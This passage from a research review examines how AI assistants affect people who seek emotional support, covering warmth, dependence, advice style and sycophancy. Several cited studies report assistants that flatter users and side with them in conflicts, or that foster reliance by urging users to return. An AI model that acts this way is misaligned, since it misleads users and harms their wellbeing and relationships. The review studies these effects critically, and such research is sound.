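Alliance with an assistant may still have value despite this result. The trial measured feeling understood, which is closest to the bond part of alliance, but not agreement on goals or tasks. Users rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100), so the warmth apparently came without better help. In therapy, a good bond may matter because it keeps people engaged in a treatment that works, and these participants weren't receiving such a treatment.

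Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found something similar with a different method. They followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, some with a neutral version, some with one that challenged them, and some had no assistant. Those with the agreeable version felt the most understood, and the feeling grew from session to session, but their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of people with the neutral or challenging version.

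### Attachment and dependence

A stronger bond can make people want more of the assistant even when it does them no measurable good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points out of 100 and their wish for future AI companionship by 5.8. People rated the warmer versions as 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. This decline is a reason for caution about preference-based training, which usually relies on such first impressions.

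The effects were strongest with moderate warmth. The warmest version put some people off, perhaps because it claimed experiences that no program could have. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical 2025 model was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

The researchers describe 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the assistant more while liking it less. The evidence is less alarming than that label suggests. Wanting rose in about 68% of people, and liking fell in 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both by chance, which is more than the 23% who did. The comparison between versions of the assistant is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics,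 it was about one more for every 11.

Heavy use is associated with worse outcomes in ordinary settings too. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely or sociable they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and started talking to ChatGPT for longer. Most people were also far from dependent, with an average emotional dependence score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

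*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, and reached 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because these users had less contact with other people. The study can't establish that companionship caused the lower wellbeing, because most users didn't answer the second survey and participants had chosen to use the service themselves. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, treats dependency-like use as documented in some groups of users, but says that nobody has yet measured how much of it chatbots cause in the population as a whole.

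Two studies disagree on whether talking about personal matters makes people more dependent on AI assistants. People whom Fang and colleagues assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who could talk about anything, but they were also less dependent on ChatGPT. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional topics increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics. The studies used different measures and comparison topics, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

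### Experiments on how the assistant replies

*How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing early advice. The 380 participants, all adults in China, recalled a recent upsetting event, such as being misunderstood or left out, and then each exchanged three messages with a companion based on GPT-5.5.

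The companion first named each participant's feeling. It then invited half of them to consider another way of seeing the event, helped them choose one step of their own and reminded them that they could manage. It soothed and reassured the others, stressed that it would always be available and encouraged them to come back. A few minutes later, everyone read about a new setback and, without the companion, wrote down how they would deal with it.

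| Measure | Guided to their own solution | Reassured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in negative feeling after the chat (7-point scale) | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| Fall in negative feeling when coping alone | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Quality of written coping plan (out of 12) | 7.92 | 7.56 |
| Intention to rely on the AI (out of 7) | 3.05 | 3.68 |
| Warmth of the companion (out of 7) | 5.58 | 5.69 |
| Helpfulness of the companion (out of 7) | 5.48 | 5.48 |

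Both styles gave the same immediate relief, and users found them equally warm and helpful. But straight after the chat, the guided group felt more able to handle their emotions (5.09 against 4.59 out of 7), and the reassured group felt a greater need for the AI (4.32 against 3.31). Their moods differed only later, when they had to manage without the companion. The reassured group then recovered less, by about half a standard deviation, and was more inclined to rely on the AI. Measuring only mood and helpfulness straight after the chat would have missed these differences. This resembles the result of Nils and Rimé's film experiment, where a new perspective helped people recover and sympathy alone did not.

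The study's design partly explains the results. The reassuring companion encouraged people to come back, so their intention to return is unsurprising. The guided group had also just practised the skills that the second task tested. The difference in written plans is more convincing because the raters didn't know which companion each person had used, but it was also the smallest difference. The study took place in one sitting, so it is unknown whether the advantage would last until the following week.

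The experiment also didn't vary how much people explored their problem. Everyone began by describing what had upset them most, and neither companion gave a list of tips. The results suggest that comfort alone isn't enough and that people benefit from working towards a step they choose themselves, but the experiment didn't test what happens when an assistant suggests a step too soon.

In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues also told GPT-4o to give some people specific, actionable advice and others general advice, which made no difference to wellbeing. But the instruction barely changed how much advice GPT-4o gave, so the result is little evidence about whether the amount matters. The instruction's effect on the density of advice was 0.02, compared with 0.52 for talking about a personal problem instead of a hobby. Even the hobby chats contained about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so no one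 in the trial used an assistant that held back from giving advice.

The other comparison, which varied how much information GPT-4o had about the user, is more useful. For half of the people seeking advice, GPT-4o received their background, questionnaire answers and written description of their problem before the chat began. These people were slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher (by 0.05, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08). The extra information therefore seems to have helped. Feng's experiment could not test this because the friend's advice never changed.

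This information helped only slightly, bringing people level with those who had talked about hobbies. But a form filled in beforehand is a poor substitute for a good question. It would probably have recorded the woman's age and how badly she slept, but it might have missed the monitor by her bed. If asking first had an effect of the same size, a trial like this one would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

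Other studies change too many things at once. The therapy chatbot that Kuta and colleagues tested began each session by finding out what the problem was and what the person hoped for, before helping them look for a small step forward. ChatGPT had no such instructions, yet it reduced depression by about the same amount. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.46 in favour of the therapy chatbot to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT. That interval is wide enough that exploring first could still have a worthwhile benefit.

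Researchers have also built chatbots that use motivational interviewing with smokers. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* tested four versions on a total of 349 people who were unsure about quitting, and measured their readiness to quit a week later. The first version only asked questions, and the later ones added reflections. The researchers tried the versions one after another on separate groups, which may have differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether the reflections helped. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* describes a simpler chatbot with scripted answers. A week after using it, 97 smokers were more confident about quitting by an average of 0.8 points on an 11-point scale. There was no comparison group, so some of that rise could have come from agreeing to think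 about smoking.

The style of a conversation can affect wellbeing. In a Stanford experiment with 2,922 people, four chatbots each led users through a structured exercise, such as expressing gratitude to a friend or retelling their life as a hero's journey. Compared with a control chatbot, all four improved wellbeing and reduced anxiety and low mood. The exercises leave most of the thinking to users, which fits Wang's result, but none starts from a problem the user brings.

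Users' complaints about early advice are easier to find. *Moodie* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a chatbot designed to support people who fear missing out on what others are doing. All 11 people who used GPT-4o found its replies too formal and lacking in emotional depth. One said that after they shared a worry, "it just says, 'Try this, I believe in you!' and stops." Another didn't know how to answer the long replies. If early advice makes people stop talking, the assistant also can't learn why the advice was wrong. But the study was small and measured what people liked, and most participants preferred emotional support to practical suggestions anyway.

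### When the assistant takes the user's side

Researchers have tested sycophancy more directly than early advice, and the results are a good reason not to judge an assistant by how much users like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave people either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies about a conflict with someone else. Those who got the sycophantic replies were less willing to repair the conflict, but they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

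This may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things. An assistant that tells the woman her brother is selfish ignores how he might see things. It has also failed to explore, since it never asked what he had said or why he might have stopped answering. Sycophancy and early advice can therefore both come from settling on an account of the problem after hearing very little.

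The experiments measured what people were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised or made the call. The effect may also depend on what the sycophantic assistant is compared with. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional study with 1,099 people and found that, compared with a neutral assistant, a sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective after one conversation about a conflict. Blame and unwillingness to make up are different outcomes, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other, but the harm looks less certain than it would from the first study alone.

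Over three weeks, the sycophantic assistant seemed to make people less satisfied with their other relationships. Its users rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version, though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the assistant raised the standard by which users judged their friends, because it made them feel understood without any effort on their part. A statistical analysis fits this explanation but can't prove it, since the researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt.

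The drop in satisfaction is small (0.20 standard deviations), and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics where agreement was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary conversations.

Users still preferred the sycophantic style. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with it. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. Letting users pick a style would therefore not solve the problem.

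### Is brief relief worth having?

Help doesn't have to last to be worthwhile. Like a painkiller, an assistant that calms someone down at three in the morning does some good even if their depression score never changes. Wellbeing questionnaires can also miss practical help. If the woman gets a door sensor and sleeps through the night, her life has improved, but a general score that also covers her job and marriage might barely change.

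This is a good reason not to conclude from the long-term results that assistants are useless. It gives less support to early advice, because people can get brief relief without advice. In the UK trial, talking about hobbies lifted people's mood more than advice did. In Wang's experiment, a style that led people towards their own next step comforted them as well as reassurance did, and left them better prepared for the next setback.

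Relief can also have a downside if it replaces something more useful. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand. If the woman closes the app feeling that the matter is settled, she may not try her brother again that evening, though he is the only other person who could take a turn with their mother.
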